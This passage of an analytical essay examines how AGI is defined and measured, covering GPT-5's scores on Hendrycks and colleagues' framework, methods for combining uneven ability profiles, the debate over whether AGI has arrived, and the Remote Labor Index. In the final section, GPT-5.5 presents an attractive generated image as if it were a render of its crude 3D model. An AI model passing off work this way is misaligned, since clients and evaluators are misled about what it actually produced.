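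Both models scored zero on all three parts. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so a conversation doesn't change the model. The model can refer to anything earlier in the same session, but the next session starts without that text, which Khoja and Hiscott call a kind of amnesia.

The test needs the new session because some models could answer many of the questions within one session by looking back at the text. Someone who read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 480,000 words in two days, and some models can take that much in a single prompt.

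### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for when an AI system uses a strength to make up for a missing ability. Their main example is using a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once, in place of long-term memory. A programmer may paste in an entire codebase because the model can't remember it from yesterday. This takes a lot of computation, the model may have trouble attending to so much material, and it stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

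Their other example is internet search. A model that looks up facts makes fewer mistakes, but its own recall is as unreliable as before. On SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions when it couldn't search, according to Khoja and Hiscott. The framework requires a rate below 5%. Search also doesn't give a model a record of its past conversations.

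Hendrycks and colleagues warn that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive. They suggest that a proper long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

But people use workarounds too. Most adults who need a phone number in two days will write it down, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts work. By this standard, an assistant that saves notes and rereads them in later sessions does have a memory. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

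Most of the memory score could depend on how this disagreement is resolved. At least six of the ten points are for things a system could record as text: preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, exact wording and lists. An assistant with well-organised notes might earn all six if the notes count as part of the system, and none if they count as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues' rule doesn't settle this, since internet search is the only external tool mentioned in it.

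Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the framework, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A written log would solve that, but it wouldn't teach the robot to notice when a plant looks unwell. The framework hardly tests this kind of learning. It gives one point for remembering procedures, and its examples are explicit rules, such as the steps for cleaning a dataset. Even full marks for memory wouldn't show that a system could learn a job over several months.

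### Memory since 2025

The zero is GPT-5's score from 2025, and developers have worked on memory since then. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) review systems that store past experiences in an organised form and retrieve the relevant ones. They report that these methods substantially improve retention and the accuracy of retrieval, but that memory "remains largely external to the model".

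They also describe how models often fail, even after storing a new fact, to update other beliefs that depend on it. For example, an assistant might record that an office has moved and still recommend the café next to the old building.

GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is some evidence of learning over shorter periods. Software that preserved the model's reasoning let it use what it had learned many moves earlier, though Hendrycks and colleagues might call that software a contortion. The result doesn't show that the model would remember a game a week later.

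A 2026 assistant with saved notes would probably score above zero on the framework's memory tests if graders allowed the notes. A model with frozen parameters and no notes would still score zero, because nothing carries over to the next session.

### How the marking rules affect the score

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 points for everything else. If the first four domains counted for 80% of the total, its score would be:

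0.8 × 36/40 + 0.2 × 21/60 = 79%

If they counted for 20%, it would be 46%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It accepts that the list of domains has a basis outside AI research, but objects that the researchers are free to choose the weights, how the tests are adapted and the conditions for using memory.

The pass marks matter as much as the weights. To earn the 2% for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. On part of one benchmark, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people, yet it earned the same zero for visual reasoning as the original GPT-4, which couldn't process images. In visual perception, a system gets 2% for being proficient at one task out of five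 and 4% only for all five, so proficiency at four tasks earns no more than proficiency at one.

One weakness can also lower scores in several domains. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a matrix IQ test when they received descriptions instead of pictures. They also describe how models did much worse on some ARC puzzles after an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic. Both results suggest that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles, but in this framework the errors lower the reasoning score. Poor vision also lowers a system's scores for working memory and speed.

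Some items, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, depend on the grader's judgement. Manual grading lets graders switch to better tests as they appear, and it prevents developers from training a model for one fixed dataset. But two graders may disagree, and the paper doesn't report how often they do.

Card-sorting results can depend heavily on the test conditions. The framework measures adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and GPT-5 scored zero. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder version, along with a full history of its moves, it did about as well as their human participants. The two teams used different formats and scoring rules, so both results could be right.

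It is also unclear what an ordinary person would score. Full marks for induction require scoring at the 90th percentile of people on matrix puzzles, so that item alone would keep about nine people in ten from reaching 100% overall. Other items require recalling a word list almost perfectly after two days or producing a short video of a bear catching a fish. A blind adult would lose at least 16 points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a much higher standard than the "well-educated adult" in their definition. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a share of the available points, not a percentage of what an educated adult can do.

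The framework leaves out touch and bodily movement, apart from moving a virtual mouse, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not the quality of a robot's arms and sensors. That is reasonable for a definition of cognitive ability, but controlling a body also takes mental skill, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to guide a robot arm around a cluttered kitchen.

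### What newer models would score

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relied on the 2025 scores.

Newer models have probably closed some of GPT-5's gaps. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning, one for card sorting and two for induction, where it struggled mainly with puzzles shown as pictures. GPT-6 Astra has since mastered picture matrices and the ARC-AGI-3 games, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as related to their adaptation test. A current model would therefore have a good chance of full marks for reasoning.

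Visual reasoning may have taken longer. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 still failed half of ClockBench, one of the five visual reasoning benchmarks. That alone would have kept its score at zero, because a system gets credit only if it scores above 80% on all five. No 2026 model can be given a new total because too many other items are untested.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing and speed, but thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had strengthened this view. The forecast depends partly on whether graders count saved notes as memory, since a system with no points for memory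 can't score above 90%.

### DeepMind's plan for comparing systems with people

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties:

- Perception
- Generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- Attention
- Learning
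- Memory
- Reasoning
- Metacognition, or knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- Executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching approach
- Problem solving
- Social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition draw on several other faculties. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it alongside every faculty.

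In their method, researchers first give the system several private tests of each faculty, in varied formats, and an independent party checks the tests and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education then takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outscores on each faculty. This percentile directly measures how the system compares with people, unlike the 57% for GPT-5.

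Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with profiles of three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median on some faculties, which they take as a sign of significant cognitive weaknesses. The second scores above the median on all ten faculties, and they expect such a system to do well in many real situations. The third outscores everyone in the sample on all of them.

The median is a harsher standard than it sounds, because few people are above average at everything. If n abilities follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, the share of people above the median on all of them is:

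1 / (n + 1)

If scores on ten faculties have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, which is about the average for tests in human batteries, roughly ten adults in eleven would fall below the median on at least one faculty. It would be odd to say that they all had significant cognitive weaknesses. A score below, say, the 5th percentile would be better evidence that a system lacks something most people have.

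### What the contest produced

Researchers can't apply this method without good tests, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing ones. In March 2026 Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle therefore launched a contest to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, the prizes totalled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five abilities and four grand prizes of $25,000.

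One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. Its co-creator describes them in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It called this a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

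The battle games give each side three creatures, and the player has to discover which are strong against which. Five human testers found the games trivial. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, but kept trying worse ones until about turn 13. When the strengths then reversed, it didn't look for a new match-up. Some models did worse because they reasoned at length and second-guessed themselves instead of relying on what had just worked.

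Claude Haiku and Qwen3-30B are small models, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the strongest systems, although some leading models also struggled. Five testers also fall far short of the representative sample that DeepMind's method requires. The co-creator doubts that scores on Turn Bench predict performance in real work, and notes that any score depends on how well the prompt brings out a model's ability.

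*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry for executive functions, which tested planning with staff schedules. The smallest had 105 slots to fill and the largest had 3,360. A conventional program calculated the best possible schedule, and each model got a score from 0 to 100 based on that standard:

| Model | Small schedules | Medium schedules | Large schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
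| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score of these four models on small and medium schedules but the second highest on large ones, so how models rank on planning depends on the size of the plan. A pass mark doesn't show these differences. In Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, the full 1% for planning requires at least 90% on two benchmarks, and GPT-5 had already earned it. The results don't compare the models with people, who might do even worse at filling 3,360 slots by hand.

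### A measured profile

The contest covered only half of DeepMind's faculties and produced separate tests rather than a profile of any system. *AwarenessBench* (2026), published that September, comes closer to one. It tests 13 cognitive functions and compares language models with three groups of people who have at least a secondary education. The best model beat all three groups on nine functions. Models were weakest in metacognition and self-awareness, and much better at understanding social and other situations.

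The models' scores were also far more uneven. The gap between the highest and lowest function averaged 45 points for the models and 9 points for the human groups. Part of this difference comes from comparing individual models with groups of people. One person may be good at social judgement and poor at judging their own confidence, while another has the opposite pattern, and averaging their scores hides both patterns. A fairer comparison would calculate the gap for each person. People's scores would probably still be more even than the models', but by less than these figures suggest.

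## How uneven scores combine into a judgement of generality

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57%, although it scored 0 for long-term memory storage. Its scores in the other nine domains, each out of 100, were 100 for both mathematics and reading and writing, 90 for general knowledge, 70 for reasoning, 60 for hearing, 40 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, and 30 for speed.

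The total is the average of these numbers. In an average, strengths make up for weaknesses, so ten more points for speed would raise GPT-5's total as much as ten more for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. But anyone using the profile to judge whether a system is generally intelligent still needs a rule for combining the scores, and the verdict depends heavily on which rule they use.

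### An average that penalises gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another:

| p | Name | Combined score |
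|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 10 |

A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 in every row. (The formula doesn't work at p = 0, because 1/p is undefined. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the n scores multiplied together, is the value it approaches there.)

Fourati doesn't pick one exponent. The proposed summary measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 58% on the ordinary average, and GPT-4 gets 7% instead of 27%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the profile, which had 50 for working memory.)

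One of the published figures needs correcting. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a product that includes a zero is zero, so the true value is 0%. The 16% comes from a small constant, 0.000001, which Fourati substitutes for any score of zero so that the calculation doesn't break down. With scores running from 0 to 1, the result is:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.16

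The paper's main text, however, uses scores from 0 to 100. On that scale, the same constant gives a geometric mean of about 10%, and a constant of one point would give 39%. The published geometric mean therefore depends mostly on the constant. The summary measure for the current profile changes less, from 23% with Fourati's constant on the 0-to-1 scale to 22% with a true zero.

The measure is very sensitive to small improvements from zero, though. These are GPT-5's results with its actual memory score and with two hypothetical ones, leaving the other nine domains alone:

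| Rule | Memory storage 0 | Memory storage 10 | Memory storage 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57 | 58 | 63 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 | 58 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 37 | 53 |
| Fourati's summary measure | 22 | 48 | 58 |

An assistant with well-organised notes might score roughly 60 for memory if graders counted the notes as memory. This decision alone would add 6 points to the ordinary average and 36 to Fourati's measure. A strict rule like Fourati's therefore makes the judgement of generality depend even more on the most disputed score in the profile.

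The result also depends on how finely the test divides abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains too, GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19%, or to 5% if each part has equal weight. Both figures are low because of a single, disputed zero on card sorting, which is worth one point in a hundred. Without the constant, they would be zero. Any person would probably score zero on something if a test divided their abilities finely enough.

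### Which rule is right?

Fourati argues for a strict rule on the grounds that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. This is plausible, but human intelligence tests don't work this way. A Full Scale IQ comes from adding up subtest scores, so a good vocabulary can make up for slow processing. This does little harm when testing people, because few have gaps as large as GPT-5's.

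Choosing the best exponent amounts to guessing how real tasks combine abilities. Suppose, to simplify, that each score is the chance of succeeding at a step that needs that ability, and that the steps are independent. If every task needs just one ability, chosen at random, GPT-5 will succeed at 57% of tasks, which is its ordinary average score. If every task needs two different abilities, it will succeed at 31%. If every task needs all ten, it will never succeed.

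Fourati compares the summary measure with scores on two other tests. GPT-5 gets 24% on the summary measure and 58% on the ordinary average. Two versions of it scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and these scores are closer to the 24%. GPT-4's 7% on the summary measure is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These matches are weak evidence, because the designers of either test could have made it easier or harder, which would have changed the scores without any change in the models. Fourati also accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and suggests reporting the summary measure alongside the ordinary average.

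### Giving central abilities more weight

Another remedy is to keep the average but give some abilities more weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights seem neutral but make a strong claim. Retention, for example, could count for more than speed, because a slow system can still learn but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

Reynolds uses an idea from the philosophy of science, the homeostatic property cluster, which is a set of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. The members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed. On this account, general intelligence consists of a set of abilities and the mechanisms that maintain them under strain. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress may rely on long-term knowledge instead.

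To weight the abilities, Reynolds combines two numbers for each ability i:

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

Here gᵢ is how strongly ability i relates to the general factor in people, and sᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on ability i. Each is scaled to add up to 1 across the ten domains. Reynolds suggests trying values of λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reporting how much the total changes.

The sample weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Memory storage gets 7%, compared with 10% under equal weights, so GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%, whereas the argument about memory would lead one to expect a fall. This happens because nearly everyone in the human studies behind gᵢ could form new memories. Those studies can show how much it matters to have a slightly better memory than other people, but not how much it matters to have none.

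Memory counts for much more in the other half of Reynolds's proposal, which measures stability. It has three parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** is whether a system's strengths and weaknesses keep their pattern after a delay, with reworded questions or without its usual aids.
- **Durable learning** is how much of some newly taught material the system still knows in fresh sessions one day, three days and seven days later.
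- **Error correction** is whether its mistakes decrease over repeated attempts with feedback.

The combined score is the geometric mean of the three. A system that scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 would get about 0.55, and one that retained nothing would get almost zero. Profile stability is a correlation, so it would be perfect even if every score halved. Reynolds therefore also tracks the average score.

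Reynolds proposes a test for whether an aid, such as a search tool or a store of notes, extends an ability or substitutes for one. Testers first impair the aid, then remove it. In an invented example, two systems both score 80% on recalling facts. One falls to 45% with the aid impaired and 20% without it, so its score mostly measured the aid. The other falls to 70% and then 65%, so it has some ability of its own. This gives graders a better procedure than arguing about definitions. But a person with severe amnesia who runs a household from a diary would also do badly without it, and it would be odd to conclude that their competence was only an illusion.

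### Failing easy tasks or hard ones

Even within one domain, an average leaves out which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They suggest arranging tasks by difficulty, h, and plotting the success rate at each level, ψ(h). The spread of successes, S, comes from:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

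where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. Generality is then 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to level 5 and nothing harder, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but S² is 10.4 for A and 41.7 for B, so A is twice as general. This fits the common complaint that jagged systems are unpredictable, since a task's difficulty is enough to predict whether A will solve it but not whether B will.

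The formula works only for comparing systems of similar overall ability. A third system that solved everything up to level 10 could do everything A can and more, yet its generality would be about a third of A's. The measure also needs an agreed scale of difficulty, because the choice of scale affects how uneven a system looks. Dhar and colleagues base their scale on the resources a task requires. A model that proves theorems but misreads clocks looks very uneven on a scale based on what people find hard. If the scale were based on what computers find hard, a person who recognises faces instantly but multiplies slowly would look just as uneven.

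### Blindness, amnesia and the severe gap

Fourati argues that a system that lacks either long-term memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average score. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that general intelligence involves directing mental resources over a persistent model of the world. It leaves open whether a system also needs continuity like a person's, given that developers can copy, reset and retrain an AI.

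Some people also have severe gaps in their abilities, which complicates treating such gaps as evidence against general intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological conditions. Like patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, the models can't recall earlier conversations. Duffy doesn't think such deficits stop someone from being generally intelligent.

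Under the strict rules, a blind adult with full marks in everything else would score zero for vision, so their geometric mean would be zero and they would get less than 40% on Fourati's summary measure. This is a serious problem for the rules, because nobody should accept those scores as a description of a blind person's intelligence. It may well be true that memory is essential to generality and sight isn't, but Fourati's formula doesn't make that distinction, so it would need a separate argument.

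A better reply from those who think a severe gap matters is that "intelligent" and "able to do what an educated adult can do" are different descriptions. Calling someone with amnesia intelligent describes their reasoning, knowledge and conversation. It doesn't imply that they could learn a new job over three months. If AGI means matching an educated adult across the whole range of abilities, a person with severe amnesia wouldn't meet the definition either. Saying so doesn't disparage them, because the definition was never meant for judging people.

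Comparing GPT-5 to a blind person also understates GPT-5's deficits. A blind person typically lacks one sense and learns about space through touch and hearing, while GPT-5 scored 40% or less in half of the ten domains. The analogy is stronger for a system whose only serious gap is memory, and newer models may be closer to that.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that large language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's University of California article about their work, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like mind or superhuman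 ability, since no individual person has all of these.

Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues consider the first two levels met and don't think the third should be necessary.

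Much of their case is about fairness. We don't look inside other people's heads before calling them intelligent, they argue, and we credit people "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than models have provided. They answer several objections by finding a human or imaginary counterpart:

| Objection to calling language models AGI | Reply from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently |
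| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They act only when someone prompts them | An oracle that answered only when asked would still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, endorses the claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived, but concedes in the title that it is jagged. This is probably the most defensible form of the claim. On this view, a system with uneven abilities can be generally intelligent for the same reason that a person with uneven abilities can.

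In the Daily Nous comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin identifies a weakness in the fairness argument. He imagines an enormous look-up table that contains a good answer to every possible question. The table wouldn't be intelligent, so good answers can't be sufficient for intelligence. Our knowledge of where an answer came from is also evidence. We can normally identify fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but not if we know that someone has been stocking the shelves with convincing fakes.

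Language models solve new problems that no table of past answers could cover, so the look-up table example doesn't show that they lack intelligence. Maudlin's point about background knowledge is stronger. We learn less from a short conversation with a machine than from one with a person, because the abilities that accompany sensible talk in people don't reliably accompany it in machines. It is therefore reasonable, and not necessarily prejudiced, to ask for more evidence from a machine.

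Another commenter, Daniel Story, objects that the argument shifts between definitions. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. When critics mention tasks that involve a body, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring these is biased towards humans, but their starting definition was also a comparison with humans. Will Conner adds that a disembodied alien speaking to us by radio might strike us as intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, which is the property in dispute.

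The chess example shows a disagreement about what intelligence is. François Chollet used almost the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that whoever learns from less experience is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues are right that the two masters play equally well today. But if both had to learn an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the one who needed a year to master chess.

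Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that success on familiar tests can't establish such competence. They cite a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

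The critics' history is broadly right, since early definitions emphasised unforeseen problems. Their picture of models that break down outside familiar tests needs updating, because GPT-6 Astra has since learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, as efficiently as most people. This gives Chen and colleagues better evidence of flexibility than they had in February. However, the new evidence comes from short games, and the critics also asked for persistent goals and reliability under uncertainty.

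A reader quoted by Leiter (2026), in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, raises a different complaint about fairness. Chen and colleagues say it would be unfair to expect a model to match specialists in every field, because no person does. The reader replies that models have memory, data and energy no person has, and that a person with the same resources would do at least as well. The reader likens the claim to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The complaint matters when judging a system's efficiency, but if AGI is defined by what a system can do, the resources it uses are no reason to mark it down.

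Much of the dispute is about how to define general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived against several families of definitions. The evidence supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance. It didn't support the claim under definitions based on ability profiles, levels of capability or efficient learning, and it was inconclusive under an economic definition. The finding on efficient learning relied on low ARC scores that newer models have far surpassed, so it needs to be reassessed.

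One of these schemes, Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", has a middle category that suits uneven systems. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scheme's 2025 update placed current systems at "emerging AGI", below "competent AGI". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, which implies that he didn't think it had arrived. Hassabis and Chen could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

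GPT-5 did not qualify as generally intelligent under the definition that compares a system with an educated adult across the full range of abilities. Current models do seem to qualify under the looser definition that Chen and colleagues use. Their strongest argument is that a standard strict enough to exclude every uneven system would exclude many people too. The strongest objection is that the word "general" loses most of its usefulness if we can no longer infer from it whether a system can do an ordinary task that nobody has tested.

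### Why a percentage is not a distance in time

A score of 57% sounds like a little over halfway to AGI, so people ask how long the rest will take. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about one point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

The calculation assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. But 10 of the 30 points gained came from the vision and hearing domains, where the first GPT-4 scored zero, and developers can't add those senses a second time. Of the 43 missing points, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4, so extending the trend in those three domains gives no date for reaching a full score.

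Progress could also be much faster than one point a month, because fixing one weakness can raise several scores. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the domains depend on one another. If GPT-5 could read images as well as an adult, it might gain about ten points: five in vision, two in reasoning, where it loses marks on picture puzzles, and three in working memory. Its speed score might also rise, since it processes images slowly. Scores on a test can also jump when a system crosses a threshold, as they did within months on ARC-AGI-3.

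The choice of rule also changes how close a model appears to be to AGI. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights, 64% with Reynolds's sample weights and about 23% on Fourati's measure, so these percentages cannot all be the fraction of the way it has come. The totals also don't measure how much work an improvement takes. On Fourati's measure, raising memory from 0 to 10 would increase the total from 22% to 48%, whether the work took a week or ten years.

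In October 2025, people looking at the same profile reached very different forecasts. Khoja and Hiscott described AI as already halfway to AGI, in response to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who had said AGI was about a decade away. *Continual Learning* concludes from the zero for memory that nobody can predict the date. These forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how hard it will be to give models a lasting memory, which a score of zero doesn't show.

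A profile is still useful to forecasters because it shows which problems remain unsolved. Hendrycks and colleagues used theirs this way in 2025, when they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They based this on a list of unsolved problems, including continual learning and invented facts, rather than extrapolating from the total score.

### Abilities that can arrive before AGI

The date of AGI may matter less than it seems, because some of the consequences people associate with it don't depend on generality. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could design and carry out cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems, one that could engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and one that could do all the work of AI research without human help.

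An AI can do serious harm without a complete ability profile. To attack a power grid, it has to be very good at programming and planning, but it doesn't need a sense of rhythm or a natural speaking voice. If it can finish the attack in one session, it doesn't need to remember anything the following week either. A zero for long-term memory is therefore weak evidence that a system couldn't do serious harm in an afternoon.

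Commercial value doesn't require generality. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of definition, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Conversely, a system could match an educated adult in all ten domains and still be unable to engineer a virus or break into a power grid, since hardly any educated adults could do either.

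## Test scores compared with real work

Psychologists judge a test partly by its predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict something outside the test. For intelligence tests, this is often job performance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) estimated the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

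The estimates differ mainly because of one statistical correction. Employers who hire by test score end up with staff whose scores are all fairly high, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between scores and job performance. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate included an upward correction for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the correction was much too large, because many of the studies had tested existing employees who had not been hired by test score. Some personnel psychologists still defend a higher figure.

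Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above the mean. On the older estimate, their expected job performance is 0.51 × 2, or about 1 standard deviation above average, and they have an 88% chance of performing better than average. On the newer estimate, the figures are 0.6 standard deviations and 74%. An employer with hundreds of applicants can still gain a lot from such a test. Both correlations come from people, though, so researchers have to give a language model real work to find out whether it can do a job.

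### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in 23 fields including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files that came with it, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

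An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run programs and edit files, receives the brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

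In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. GPT-5 managed four. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, out of almost $144,000 for the whole set. Evaluators found 46% of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

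The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all of the agents' work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as that work improves.

The best score rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, puts Fable 5 at 16.1% because the agent had attempted only 218 of the projects by then. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

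Part of the rise came from better equipment, but the models had clearly improved too. For the Fable 5 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same equipment and reached only 6.3% and 8.3%. However, Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

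Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators (%) | Automated judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch this, and AI judges are bad at operating 3D software. The automated judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it can track progress, but its scores overstate what they can do.

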